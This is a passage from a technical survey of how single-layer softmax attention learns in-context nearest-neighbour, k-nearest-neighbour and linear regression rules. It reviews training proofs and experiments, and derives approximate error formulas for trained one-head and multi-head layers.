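Any weight on another example raises the error because it reduces the weight on the right label and mixes in an irrelevant one. A wider window helps when the function is smooth or the labels are noisy, but neither is true here, so the error is zero only when $a_*=1$. The model is trained to predict the nearest neighbour's label, so the open question is whether gradient descent can reach the nearest-neighbour rule, not whether a head would learn it on other data.

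Li and colleagues freeze the value matrix and train only the key-query matrix. They include the query's token in the attention, with a label of zero, and give every token an extra coordinate to mark which one is the query. All the trained weights start at zero except one, which starts at a large negative number $-c$ and suppresses the query's attention to itself.

Symmetry does much of the remaining work. The inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so the gradient for the part of the matrix that compares inputs is always a multiple of the identity. The other gradients vanish, apart from the one for $c$. A problem with $(d+2)^2$ weights reduces to two numbers, and the prediction is

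$$\hat y(q)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\omega\,x_i\cdot q}\,y_i}{\sum_j e^{\omega\,x_j\cdot q}+e^{\omega-c}} .$$

The term $e^{\omega-c}$ is the query's weight on itself. If $c$ were zero, this weight would exceed the weight of every example, because the query is closer to itself than to any example, and it would pull the prediction toward zero.

### Why the scale keeps growing

The loss is not convex, so the standard guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum doesn't apply. Li and colleagues show this on the line $\omega=0$. As $c$ rises from minus infinity to infinity, the squared error falls from 1 to $1-1/n$ and flattens out at both ends, which a convex function cannot do. Softmax heads with a fixed value scale have this problem in general. Their predictions stay within the range of the labels, so when the labels are bounded the loss is bounded too, and a bounded convex function on a whole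 line must be constant.

Nonconvexity is less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least if we mask out the query's own token. Write $s_i=x_i\cdot q$ for the scores before scaling and $\bar s=\sum_i a_i s_i$ for their weighted average. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $\omega$ is

$$-2a_*(s_*-\bar s)+2\sum_i a_i^2(s_i-\bar s)\;\le\;-2\,(s_*-\bar s)\Big(a_*-\sum_i a_i^2\Big).$$

The inequality holds because no $s_i$ exceeds $s_*$. For $\omega\ge0$, the nearest example has the largest weight, so $\sum_i a_i^2\le a_*$ and the right-hand side is never positive. Raising $\omega$ therefore reduces the error on every prompt. Gradient descent keeps increasing $\omega$ indefinitely, since the model would copy the nearest label exactly only if $\omega$ were infinite.

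Most of the difficulty in the proof comes from the query's token, because a larger $\omega$ also increases that token's weight unless $c$ grows fast enough. The theorem requires $c$ to start above a threshold that depends on $n$ and $d$, and the prompt to contain at least order $\sqrt d\log d$ examples. Under these conditions, Li and colleagues conclude that the loss goes to zero, with $\omega$ and $c$ both growing like the logarithm of the number of training steps $t$. Their bound on the loss is a polynomial in $n$ and $d$ divided by $\log t$. If the loss fell at that rate, halving it would require squaring the number of steps.

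The true rate is probably better. Near-ties cause most of the remaining error at large $\omega$, because the softmax splits its weight between two examples whose scores differ by less than about $1/\omega$. The chance of such a near-tie is of order $1/\omega$, and so is the loss. In three dimensions, where the scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared error of a masked head is about $0.19\,n/\omega$ for large $\omega$. With 16 examples, reducing the error to 1% of the label variance requires an $\omega$ of about 310.

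If the loss is proportional to $1/\omega$, its slope is proportional to $1/\omega^2$, and an $\omega$ that grows at that rate is proportional to $t^{1/3}$. Halving the error then takes eight times as many steps. The proof of the logarithmic upper bound on $\omega$ fails for large $\omega$ because it applies Jensen's inequality to $ze^{-z}$. This is valid for $z$ between 0 and 2, but $z$ here is $2\omega$ times a difference in scores, which can exceed 2 when $\omega$ is large.

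The printed proof also uses the same bound to keep the query's weight on itself small, so it has a gap at that point. The conclusion is still likely to be right, since a later proof for a very similar head reaches it by a different argument.

### New tasks and experiments

The trained head approximates a fixed rule, so it should also follow that rule on other data. Li and colleagues prove this for any test prompts with inputs on the sphere and labels of size at most $R$, regardless of how the inputs and labels depend on each other. Suppose that, compared with the nearest example, every example with a different label is farther from the query by at least $\delta$ in squared distance. The head's output then differs from the nearest example's label by at most order $Rn\,t^{-p\delta}$, where $p$ depends on $n$ and $d$. Prompts without this margin add an error proportional to their probability.

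If the labels are whole numbers, rounding the output gives the nearest neighbour's label after enough training steps. Li and colleagues understate how many steps this takes, giving only the logarithm of the number their own bound implies.

The guarantee is that the trained head imitates the nearest-neighbour rule, which may be a poor rule for the new task. If the task is a smooth function with noisy labels, for example, the head would copy the nearest example's label, including all of its noise.

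In their experiments, Li and colleagues trained heads from random Gaussian weights instead of the special starting point. They used stochastic gradient descent for 2,000 passes over 10,000 prompts, with 16, 32 or 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. The training loss fell in every setting, more slowly with more examples and more dimensions.

On a shifted test set with Gaussian labels and $\delta=0.1$, the error fell much faster than the training loss. Li and colleagues credit the margin, but they also made the test easier by copying each query from one of the example inputs, so the head only had to find an exact match.

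### Several neighbours, one at a time

Predictions from a single nearest neighbour are noisy, so statisticians often combine the $k$ nearest labels instead. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) asked whether a softmax head can learn to do this when the labels are 1 or −1 and the prediction is the majority vote.

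A single attention pass cannot take a majority vote among several nearest neighbours. The reason is easiest to see for $k=3$, with a head that weights each label by a function $b$ of distance. Suppose the three nearest examples are at distances $r_1<r_2<r_3$ from the query. The two farther labels must be able to outweigh the nearest, so $b(r_2)+b(r_3)>b(r_1)$. Now suppose two examples are added closer than $r_1$. The example at $r_1$ becomes the third neighbour, and those at $r_2$ and $r_3$ should no longer affect the result. If the two new labels disagree, the label at $r_1$ must determine the result, whichever new example has which label and even if the labels at $r_2$ and $r_3$ both oppose it. That requires $b(r_1)>b(r_2)+b(r_3)$, which contradicts the first inequality.

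The softmax divides all the attention weights by the same positive number, so it cannot change the sign of the vote. Wu and Cao prove more generally that, for every odd $k$ from 3 to $n-2$, every one-layer, one-head model with finite weights fails on some prompt with clearly separated distances.

The solution is chain-of-thought, in which a model generates intermediate tokens and uses them as input before answering. Wu and Cao give every token its own position vector, perpendicular to all the others. At each step, the head attends to one example and adds that example's label and position vector to a running copy of the query. The new token therefore contains the sum of the labels so far and a record of which examples they came from.

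That record stops the head from choosing the same example again. An unchosen example has score $\omega\,x_i\cdot q$, while a chosen one has score $\omega\,x_i\cdot q+\beta$, with $\beta$ close to $-2\omega$. Since $x_i\cdot q$ lies between −1 and 1, a penalty of $2\omega$ puts every chosen example below every unchosen one. The query's own token scores $\omega+\beta$, about $-\omega$, and the later running copies score even lower. After $k$ steps, the label slot holds the sum of the labels of the $k$ nearest examples, and the sign of that sum is the majority vote.

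With examples at 0, 60 and 180 degrees on the unit circle and a query at 10 degrees, the first-step scores divided by $\omega$ are 0.98, 0.64 and −0.98 for the examples and −1 for the query. The head therefore picks the example at 0 degrees. The penalty lowers that example's score to −1.02, and the second step picks the example at 60 degrees. In the third step, the example at 180 degrees has the highest score, −0.98, but the query token's score is only 0.015 lower. $\omega$ must be about 300 for the query's weight to fall to roughly 1% of that example's.

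Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent finds these weights, on almost the same data as Li and colleagues. The value matrix is again frozen, but the key-query matrix starts entirely at zero, so training itself has to suppress the query's token. The theorem requires $d\ge2$, a small enough step size and at least order $\sqrt d$ examples. As training continues, $\omega$ goes to infinity, $\beta$ to minus infinity, $\beta/\omega$ to −2 and the loss to zero, but Wu and Cao give no convergence rate.

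The ratio settles at −2 because different errors change the two parameters. If the penalty is smaller than $2\omega$, the query's token can still get the most attention weight on prompts whose examples are all far from the query, and the gradient strengthens the penalty. If the penalty is clearly larger than $2\omega$, the query's weight is exponentially small and $\beta$ almost stops changing, while near-ties between examples keep increasing $\omega$ until $2\omega$ roughly equals the penalty.

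The model is trained only on the first step. The target is the correct token after one choice, which includes the position vector of the nearest example and so identifies the example the head should have picked. The same weights then work for any $k$ up to $n$ when the model runs for $k$ steps, provided that the examples are at distinct distances from the query and none is exactly opposite it. Dividing the final sum by $k$ would give the nearest-neighbour average used in regression. Training fixes the attention window of a single-pass model, but here a user can widen it after training by running more steps.

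In experiments with $d=10$ and $n=20$, accuracy for $k=1$, 3 and 5 approached 100% after 10,000 training steps. Models trained to give the answer for $k=3$ or 5 in one pass did substantially worse. Wu and Cao started these runs from random weights and report that also training the value matrix led to the same structure.

The paper describes the 1,000 test prompts as having a distance margin of 0.1, but this cannot be the margin in its theorems. Twenty distances at least 0.1 apart and no larger than 1.9 would have to be exactly 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.9, which random sampling would never produce. The test presumably required a gap between fewer of the distances.

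### Looking up an exact match

None of these labels come from a linear function, which is the standard case for the gradient-descent account. In *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) had already proved that softmax attention converges in training on linear tasks, but with unusual inputs. Each input is one of $m$ perpendicular unit vectors, which they call features, and the same vectors recur across prompts. The label is $w\cdot x$ without noise, where the coordinates of $w$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one.

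On such inputs, a linear function amounts to a table of $m$ values, one for each feature. The value at one feature is uncorrelated with the values at the others. Because the prompt is long compared with $m$, it almost certainly contains an example with the query's feature, and the head can copy that example's label. Least squares would return the same number, so predictions in this setting can't show whether the head is using a lookup or a regression method.

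Linear attention can also ignore the other features, because their dot products with the query are zero. But it adds up the matching labels without dividing by how many there are, and that number varies from prompt to prompt. If all features are equally likely, the best linear-attention head leaves a fraction

$$\frac{m-1}{n+m-1}$$

of the label variance unexplained. For 10 features and 100 examples this is 8.3%. A softmax head with a very large scale fails only when the query's feature is missing from the prompt, which happens about once in 38,000 prompts. Softmax attention can thus be far better than linear attention on linear tasks when the inputs repeat exactly.

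Huang and colleagues fix the value scale at one, mask out the query's token and start the key-query matrix at zero, so every example initially gets equal attention. When the $m$ features are about equally common, the score for a match starts to rise at a rate of order $1/m^2$, because a given feature is the query in about one of every $m$ prompts and then has about $1/m$ of the attention. Scores for mismatches change about $m$ times more slowly. The match score must reach about $\log m$ before the matching examples get a substantial share of the attention, and the number of steps this takes is of order $m^2\log m$ divided by the step size. Bringing the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum then takes a number of steps proportional to $m/\epsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor.

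This is much faster than the $1/\epsilon^3$ that the cube-root estimate gives for a masked head on the sphere. With perpendicular vectors, a match and a mismatch always differ by a fixed amount, so there are no near-ties to separate.

If one feature is far more common than the rest, training proceeds in stages. The head soon predicts well when the query has the common feature. When the query has a rare feature, most of the initial attention goes to examples with the common feature because there are so many of them. Training first lowers the score between the rare and common features to about $-\tfrac12\log m$, then mainly raises the score between the query and examples that share its feature. The rare features eventually reach the same accuracy as the common one.

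The trained head works for any new weight vector $w$, even one that could not occur in training, but not for every input. The key-query matrix starts at zero, and training changes it only in directions that the features span. New inputs perpendicular to all the features would get equal scores, so the head would average all their labels.

*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear functions on a finite set of features. In this setting, the gradients grow with the Lipschitz constant $L$ and with the gap between features, so the attention scores change faster when the functions are steeper. The same effect may have occurred in the ReLU experiments of Collins and colleagues.

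### Limits of the training proofs

The proofs for nearest neighbours and exact matches assume a fixed value matrix, which rules out the stationary point at $\omega=\mu=0$ described above. They also assume exact gradients of the expected loss, as if the training data were unlimited, and starting weights that are all zero except for the large negative one in the setup of Li and colleagues. On the sphere, these starting weights preserve the symmetry that lets the proof track only two numbers. The experiments from random weights suggest that learning does not require these starting weights.

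The lack of label noise matters more. In the setting of Li and colleagues, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$ to the squared error, which favours spreading the weight. For large $\omega$ and at least three dimensions, spreading the weight reduces this noise term by more than it increases the rest of the error once $\sigma^2$ is above about 0.39, so the best $\omega$ is finite. The best window also has a finite width on smooth functions with noisy labels. These proofs cover only scales that grow without limit, so they don't show that gradient descent stops at the right finite value. They also don't cover linear tasks with Gaussian inputs, the setting of the linear-attention results.

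All of these models have one layer and one head. Some other proofs about softmax training allow several heads, but very few allow several layers. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two earlier multilayer analyses. Both use data generated from discrete causal graphs and train the attention layers one at a time. In ordinary training, all layers change together, so the inputs to each later layer keep changing while it trains.

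## Weights read from trained layers on linear tasks

An experiment can avoid the restrictions of the training proofs by training a complete softmax layer in the ordinary way and then reading its weights. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for layers with one to four heads in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* and developed an approximate theory of the results. Training produced a kernel smoother in the one-head layer and something very close to a step of gradient descent in layers with two or more heads.

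### What the trained layers contain

The main experiments use standard Gaussian inputs with $d=5$ and prompts of $n=40$ examples. The labels are $w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2=0.1$. Each coordinate of $w$ has variance $1/d$, so the noiseless labels have variance one. Training started from PyTorch's default random weights and ran for 500,000 steps of Adam, with 256 new prompts per step. It adjusted every head's key, query and value matrices, along with the output matrix that maps a head's result back into the token.

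Each active head soon settled into a simple form and kept it. Its scores were a multiple of the dot product $x_i\cdot q$, with no contribution from the labels, and its values contained only the labels. Two numbers per head therefore determine the whole prediction, the key-query scale $\omega_h$ and the value scale $\mu_h$:

$$\hat y(q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mu_h\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{(h)}y_i ,$$

where $a_i^{(h)}$ is the softmax weight on example $i$ at scale $\omega_h$. Collins and colleagues had assumed a head of this form. Here training arrived at it without being told to.

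A layer with one head learned $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$. In a layer with two heads, one learned $\omega\approx0.127$ and $\mu\approx3.50$, and the other learned $\omega\approx-0.127$ and $\mu\approx-3.50$. In a layer with four heads, one head had positive $\omega$ and $\mu$, two had negative $\omega$ and $\mu$, and the last had both close to zero. The two negative heads had the same $\omega$, so together they acted as a single head whose $\mu$ was the sum of theirs, about −3.5. The four-head layer therefore computed the same function as the two-head layer. All the layers with two or more heads had the same error on test prompts, and the one-head layer had a higher error.

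### An approximate formula for the error

He and colleagues explain these numbers with an approximation to the training loss that follows from a property of Gaussian distributions. Multiplying a standard Gaussian density by $e^{\omega x\cdot q}$ gives another Gaussian with the same spread, centred at $\omega q$. In a long prompt, a head's weighted average of the inputs is therefore close to $\omega q$, and its output is close to $\mu\omega\,(w\cdot q)$. The answer is right on average if $\mu\omega=1$.

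The same property means the head is not local on these inputs. At $\omega=0.52$, the examples it weights most heavily are centred about halfway between the origin and the query, and they are as widely spread as the inputs themselves. Raising $\omega$ moves the centre without narrowing the spread, whereas on the unit sphere it narrows the window around the query. A head trained on Gaussian inputs is a kernel smoother in the sense that its weights are positive, sum to one and grow with the dot product, but it does not rely on the examples nearest the query.

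Because a prompt is finite, the average also contains random error, proportional to $\sum_i a_i^2$. For long prompts this sum is about $e^{\omega^2|q|^2}/n$, and $|q|^2$ is $d$ on average. Combining the two effects for all heads gives the expected squared error above the noise level $\sigma^2$,

$$E=\Big(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2+\kappa\sum_{h,h'}\mu_h\mu_{h'}\,e^{d\,\omega_h\omega_{h'}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}.$$

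The first term is the error from predicting too small or too large a slope. The second comes from the limited number of examples. It contains $1+\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$ because, even with noiseless labels, the average is inaccurate when the prompt's inputs happen to be unbalanced. In the experiments, $\kappa=0.0275$ and $\kappa d=0.1375$.

### The best single head

For one head the formula is

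$$E=(1-\mu\omega)^2+\kappa\,\mu^2e^{d\omega^2}.$$

This is quadratic in $\mu$, with its minimum at $\mu=\omega/(\omega^2+\kappa e^{d\omega^2})$. Substituting that value leaves

$$E=\frac{1}{1+\omega^2e^{-d\omega^2}/\kappa},$$

so the best $\omega$ maximizes $\omega^2e^{-d\omega^2}$. The derivative is $2\omega\,(1-d\omega^2)\,e^{-d\omega^2}$, which is zero at $\omega=1/\sqrt d$. At that scale,

$$\mu\omega=\frac{1}{1+e\kappa d},\qquad E=\frac{e\kappa d}{1+e\kappa d}.$$

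Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) had already found this optimum in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. They proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to it from suitable starting weights when the dimension and the prompt length are both large.

The scale $1/\sqrt d$ is a compromise. A small $\omega$ makes the weights nearly equal, so the head's output is mostly the average of the labels, which does not depend on the query. Recovering the slope then requires a large $\mu$, which also magnifies this useless average. A large $\omega$ avoids that problem but puts most of the weight on a few examples.

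### Two opposite heads as one gradient step

A second head can cancel the plain average. Give the heads key-query scales $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ and value scales $m$ and $-m$. For small $\gamma$, the exponential is nearly linear, and

$$a_i^{(\pm)}\approx\frac1n\big(1\pm\gamma\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot q\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in the prompt. It appears because the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. Subtracting one head from the other removes the constant part, leaving

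$$\hat y(q)\approx\frac{2m\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot q .$$

This is the one-step gradient descent predictor with step size $2m\gamma$, except that it first subtracts the prompt's average input from each input. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent. For Gaussian inputs the average is close to zero, so subtracting it makes little difference.

The approximate loss determines the step size. For two opposite heads it is

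$$E=(1-2m\gamma)^2+4\kappa m^2\sinh(d\gamma^2),$$

which is smallest at $2m=\gamma/\big(\gamma^2+\kappa\sinh(d\gamma^2)\big)$. The resulting error keeps falling as $\gamma$ shrinks, because $\sinh(z)/z$ is smallest at $z=0$. In the limit, $m$ grows without bound while the product of the scales stays finite:

$$2m\gamma\to\frac{1}{1+\kappa d}=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)d/n},\qquad E\to\frac{\kappa d}{1+\kappa d}.$$

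With the experiment's values, the formula gives a step size of 0.879. Although it came from an approximation, direct calculation shows that it gives the exact optimum for gradient descent on centred inputs, for any $n$ and $d$. Without centring, the best step size is $n/\big(n+1+d(1+\sigma^2)\big)$, or 0.860.

More heads cannot improve on this limit. Expanding the exponentials in $E$ as power series, with $p=\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h$, gives

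$$E=(1-p)^2+\kappa\Big[\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\Big)^2+d\,p^2+\frac{d^2}{2}\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h^2\Big)^2+\cdots\Big].$$

Every term in the bracket is a square, so $E$ is at least $(1-p)^2+\kappa d\,p^2$, whose minimum over $p$ is $\kappa d/(1+\kappa d)$. He and colleagues prove optimality only among layers whose active heads all have the same $|\omega_h|$. They use this expansion to study training, but it also extends the optimality result to any number of heads with any scales.

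For a single head at $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, the bracketed terms in the expansion sum to $\mu^2\left(1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac16+\cdots\right)=e\mu^2$. In this series, the first 1 comes from the plain average, the second is the unavoidable term $d\,p^2$, and the remaining 0.72 comes from uneven weights. With two opposite heads and a small $\gamma$, only the second term remains.

### Comparing the formulas with the learned weights

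The next table sets the learned numbers beside the formulas. The errors are arithmetic from the approximate loss, not measurements.

| Quantity | One head, learned | One head, optimum | Two heads, learned | Two heads, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of $\omega$ | 0.52 | 0.447 | 0.127 | toward 0 |
| Size of $\mu$ | 1.42 | 1.63 | 3.50 | without bound |
| Sum of $\mu_h\omega_h$ | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
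| Approximate $E$ | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

For two heads, the formula for the best value scale gives 3.47 at the learned $\gamma=0.127$, within 1% of the trained value. For one head, the predicted product of the two scales matches the trained one, but the trained $\omega$ is 16% larger than predicted, a difference He and colleagues ignore when they write $0.52\approx1/\sqrt d$.

Their formal proof bounds the approximation error only when every $|\omega_h|$ is at most 0.1, whatever the prompt length, so it doesn't cover either trained layer. The support for the formula at the trained layers' weight sizes is numerical. In plots for two opposite heads, the true and approximate losses agreed well unless $\omega$ and $\mu$ were both large. With four heads, training on the approximate loss closely reproduced real training.

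One weakness of the formula is that it replaces $|q|^2$ by its average. Queries longer than average produce disproportionately large errors because $|q|^2$ is in an exponent. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, take the whole distribution of $|q|^2$ into account. For long prompts without label noise, their error for a single head is

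$$\frac{v^2}{n}\Big(\frac{v^2}{v^2-2}\Big)^{d/2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{v^2-2}\Big),\qquad v=\frac1\omega .$$

At $d=5$, the single head's error is smallest at $\omega\approx0.35$, where it is about $19/n$. One gradient step has error $6/n$ in the same limit, so the single head's error is 3.2 times as large, rather than $e\approx2.7$ times.

This correction moves the predicted $\omega$ further from the learned 0.52. The rest of the discrepancy probably comes from the short prompt. In both formulas, $\sum_i a_i^2$ grows without limit as $\omega$ or the query's length increases, but the true sum cannot exceed one, so with only 40 examples the formulas overstate the penalty for a large $\omega$.

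Cui and colleagues also prove, without relying on the trained weights, that two heads can achieve a lower error than the best single head. They describe a family of two-head layers by a parameter $c$, where $c=1$ corresponds to the best single head. The loss has a local maximum at $c=1$, so some value between 0 and 1 must give a lower error.

### How large the advantage is

Under the approximate loss, a single head needs $e$ times as many examples to match two heads, because its error contains $e\kappa d$ where theirs contains $\kappa d$. Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$ for long prompts, so the second head improves only the constant. He and colleagues nevertheless say that it significantly improves the statistical rate, and they call the single head a nonparametric predictor and the pair a parametric one. The slower rates of Collins and colleagues came from fixing $\mu=1$ and giving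 the tasks random intercepts. Here the value scale can correct the slope, so the head doesn't need a narrow window.

The two-head layer's error is also further from the best achievable than the paper's summary suggests. One optimally sized gradient step has an exact error of 0.143 above the noise level with centring and 0.140 without. Ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor here, has an error of only about 0.014 above the noise level, according to the limit formula for large $n$ and $d$ with $d/n=1/8$. He et al. call the learned layer nearly Bayes-optimal up to a proportional factor, but their theorem compares total errors, which include the noise in the query's own label. In this setting, the theorem implies that the gradient step's total error is at most 2.1 times that of ridge regression, and the actual ratio in the limit is 1.9. Subtracting the shared noise of 0.1 from both errors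 raises this ratio to almost nine. The bound also becomes useless as the noise goes to zero, when ridge regression recovers $w$ exactly from enough examples and one gradient step does not.

### A smoother in each head, gradient descent in the layer

To show how the two descriptions fit together, the table applies the learned two-head weights to the three unit-circle examples from the earlier worked example, with the query again at 10 degrees. Because training used Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, only the pattern of the weights is meaningful here, not the accuracy of the prediction.

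| Part of the layer | 0° | 60° | 180° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, positive head | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Attention weights, negative head | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Total weight on each label | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.35 | 0 |

Each of the two heads takes a weighted average that doesn't depend much on the query. One gives slightly more weight to the examples most similar to the query, and the other to the least similar. The layer subtracts the second average from the first and multiplies the small difference by 3.5. This gives the example opposite the query a large negative weight, which no single softmax head with a positive value scale can produce.

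Each head in this layer is therefore a kernel smoother, but the sum of the two heads performs gradient descent, which neither head does alone. Someone who examined only one head could miss that the layer as a whole has no preference for nearby examples. The sum determines how the layer behaves on new data. Like linear attention, the trained pair relies on opposite inputs having opposite labels.

The pair differs from linear attention only in that its weights on the labels sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every label therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, so the layer ignores any intercept. The training tasks had no intercept. If they had one, a third head with $\omega=0$ and $\mu=1$ could add the average label, and the three heads together would fit an affine function by one gradient step on centred inputs.

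### How training produces opposite signs

The same power series explains how the signs arise. Near the start of training all the scales are small, and apart from higher-order terms

$$E\approx1-2\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h+\kappa\Big(\sum_h\mu_h\Big)^2 .$$

The second term pushes each $\mu_h$ in the direction of $\omega_h$ and vice versa. If the two have opposite signs, they move toward zero until one crosses it. Once the signs agree, both grow exponentially in magnitude. The last term shifts all the value scales by the same amount until they sum to zero. Nonzero value scales that sum to zero must include both signs, and since each $\omega_h$ matches the sign of its $\mu_h$, the layer ends up with both positive and negative heads.

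This also shows that the stationary point at $\omega=\mu=0$ is unstable, so small random starting weights were enough for these runs to escape it.

Later in training, the higher powers of $\omega_h$ matter. For a given $p$ and total size of the value scales, the odd-power terms are smallest when all active heads have the same $|\omega_h|$. The even-power terms then vanish because the value scales sum to zero. Only the total value scales of the positive and negative heads affect the prediction, so different runs can divide these totals among the heads differently and leave some heads unused.

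He and colleagues describe three phases of gradient flow on the approximate loss when two heads start at small, exactly opposite values. In the first phase, $\omega$ and $\mu$ grow together. In the second, growth slows and $\omega$ peaks, at about 0.57 for the experiment's values of $n$, $d$ and $\sigma^2$. In the third, $\omega$ declines while $\mu$ keeps rising, and their product stays almost constant. Using a heuristic analysis of this last phase, they predict that $\omega$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is training time. In the layers trained with Adam, $\omega$ also rose and then fell.

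The learned value of 0.127 therefore has no special significance. It is roughly where training stopped making progress, and He and colleagues report that it depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The loss barely changes with $\omega$ when $\omega$ is small. With the best $\mu$ for each $\omega$, the approximate $E$ is 0.1209 as $\omega\to0$, 0.1210 at $\omega=0.127$ and 0.124 at $\omega=0.3$.

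### Prompts longer than those in training

He et al. trained softmax and linear attention on prompts with 40 examples and tested them on prompts with 10 to 100. Softmax attention's error kept falling as the prompts grew, whether it had one head or several. Linear attention's error started to rise once the prompts had more than 40 examples.

A linear head trained on 40 examples becomes less accurate with longer prompts because linear attention adds up contributions from all the examples, and training sets the size of each contribution for a sum over 40. With 80 examples, the same weights produce a prediction twice as large on average, as if the gradient step had doubled. By the exact error formula for one gradient step, the head's error above the noise level is 0.14 with 40 examples, 0.76 with 80 and 1.62 with 100. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Softmax attention doesn't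 have this problem because it divides by a sum over the examples in the prompt.

If linear attention divides its sum by the current number of examples, its error at 100 examples drops to about 0.07. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of normalizing by prompt length, which linear attention can do without softmax's exponential.

The softmax layers don't adapt fully either. Their scales stay at the values that suited 40 examples, which underestimate the slope to limit the effect of random error. As prompts get longer, the two-head layer's slope approaches 89% of the true one, leaving an error of about 0.013, while the single head's approaches 74%, leaving an error of about 0.07. Within the tested range, the underestimate adds little to the two-head layer's error. At 100 examples that error is about 0.065, compared with 0.062 for a centred gradient step of the best size for that length.

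### Replacing the exponential

If the two-head layer uses only normalization and a nearly linear response, other functions should work as well as the exponential. He and colleagues tested this by computing the attention weights as $f(s_i)/\sum_j f(s_j)$ from the scores $s_i$, with $f(s)$ equal to $1+\tanh s$, $1+Cs$ or $(1+Cs)^2$ for several values of $C$. Each function is close to $1+C_f s$ for small scores, where $C_f$ is its slope at zero, so the same expansion as before gives a gradient step of size $2C_f\,|\omega|\,|\mu|$.

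Training again produced opposite heads in every case, and the layers again worked on longer prompts. The individual scales varied considerably between the functions, with $|\omega|$ between 0.13 and 0.37 and $|\mu|$ between 1.7 and 3.5. The step sizes varied much less:

| Function $f(s)$ | Step size |
|---|---|
| $e^s$ | 0.887 |
| $1+Cs$ | 0.879 to 0.881 |
| $1+\tanh s$ | 1.004 |
| $(1+Cs)^2$ | 1.012 to 1.013 |

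The predicted value is 0.879, and the values in the last two rows exceed it by about 15%. But He and colleagues regard all these values as consistent because they are close to one.

Most of that gap comes from using the slope at zero when the scores aren't small enough. For Gaussian inputs, the slope a pair of heads recovers in a long prompt is $2|\omega|\,|\mu|$ times the average of $f'(s)$ divided by the average of $f(s)$. With a query of typical length, this gives 0.92 for the squared function and 0.91 for the hyperbolic tangent, and leaves the values for the other two functions unchanged. The layers therefore agree more closely than the paper's figures indicate. The experiment supports the view that, on linear tasks, the exponential matters mainly through its first-order behaviour.

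### Correlated inputs

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a plain gradient step recovers the slope unevenly. Linear attention compensates with a preconditioner, and softmax layers appear to learn the same correction. He and colleagues trained two heads on inputs whose coordinates $i$ and $j$ had covariance $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The heads' value scales were again opposite in sign and about as large as before. The key-query matrices changed from multiples of the identity to $\gamma\,\Omega$ in one head and $-\gamma\,\Omega$ in the other, with the same positive definite matrix $\Omega$. The difference between the heads is then approximately a gradient step with preconditioner $\Omega$.

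If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best preconditioner for one uncentred step is, up to a scale factor, the inverse of

$$\tilde\Sigma=\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+d\sigma^2}{n}\,I .$$

For an infinitely long prompt this is $\Sigma$, and the step recovers the slope equally well in all directions. For $n=40$ the second term is $0.1375\,I$, and the step recovers on average 91% of the slope in a direction where the inputs have variance 2, but only 77% where they have variance 0.5. It shrinks the estimate more in directions where the inputs vary little because the examples contain little information about the slope there.

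The learned matrices are closer in structure to $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ than to $\Sigma^{-1}$. For this covariance, the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are zero for coordinates two or more apart. The learned matrices had small nonzero entries for coordinates two apart, as $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$ does. He and colleagues conjecture that the learned matrices match $\tilde\Sigma^{-1}$, and their evidence is a visual comparison of matrices from one setting.

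### Several tasks in one layer

Training can also produce arrangements other than opposite pairs. Chen and colleagues studied labels with several components, each a separate linear task that depends on its own part of the input. They proved that, with enough heads, gradient flow leads to a single head dominating the prediction for each task, with the best single-head weights for that task. The loss first falls slowly as small differences emerge in how much each head contributes to each task, then drops suddenly as each head specializes in one task, and finally levels off. When the tasks are similar and there are as many heads as tasks, the final error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The best layer with only one head has an error larger by a factor of the number of heads.

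The starting weights in this theorem rule out opposite pairs. Each head's key and query matrices start equal, which makes its key-query scales nonnegative. In this symmetric setup, the two matrices also receive equal gradients, so they stay equal and the scales stay nonnegative. He and colleagues start from random weights, which can have either sign.

The layers were trained on two tasks with six input coordinates. The first label depended on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. A single head used one set of attention weights for both labels, with a slightly larger key-query scale for the two shared coordinates (0.5, compared with 0.42 for the others). Two heads formed an opposite pair that also served both tasks. With four heads, each task had its own pair, which did not use the coordinates irrelevant to that task.

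The trained three-head layer approximated a separate gradient step for each of the two tasks, although two separate pairs of positive and negative heads would require four heads. One of its heads acted as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second. He et al. call this superposition, meaning that several functions are stored in shared components. The arrangement varied between runs.

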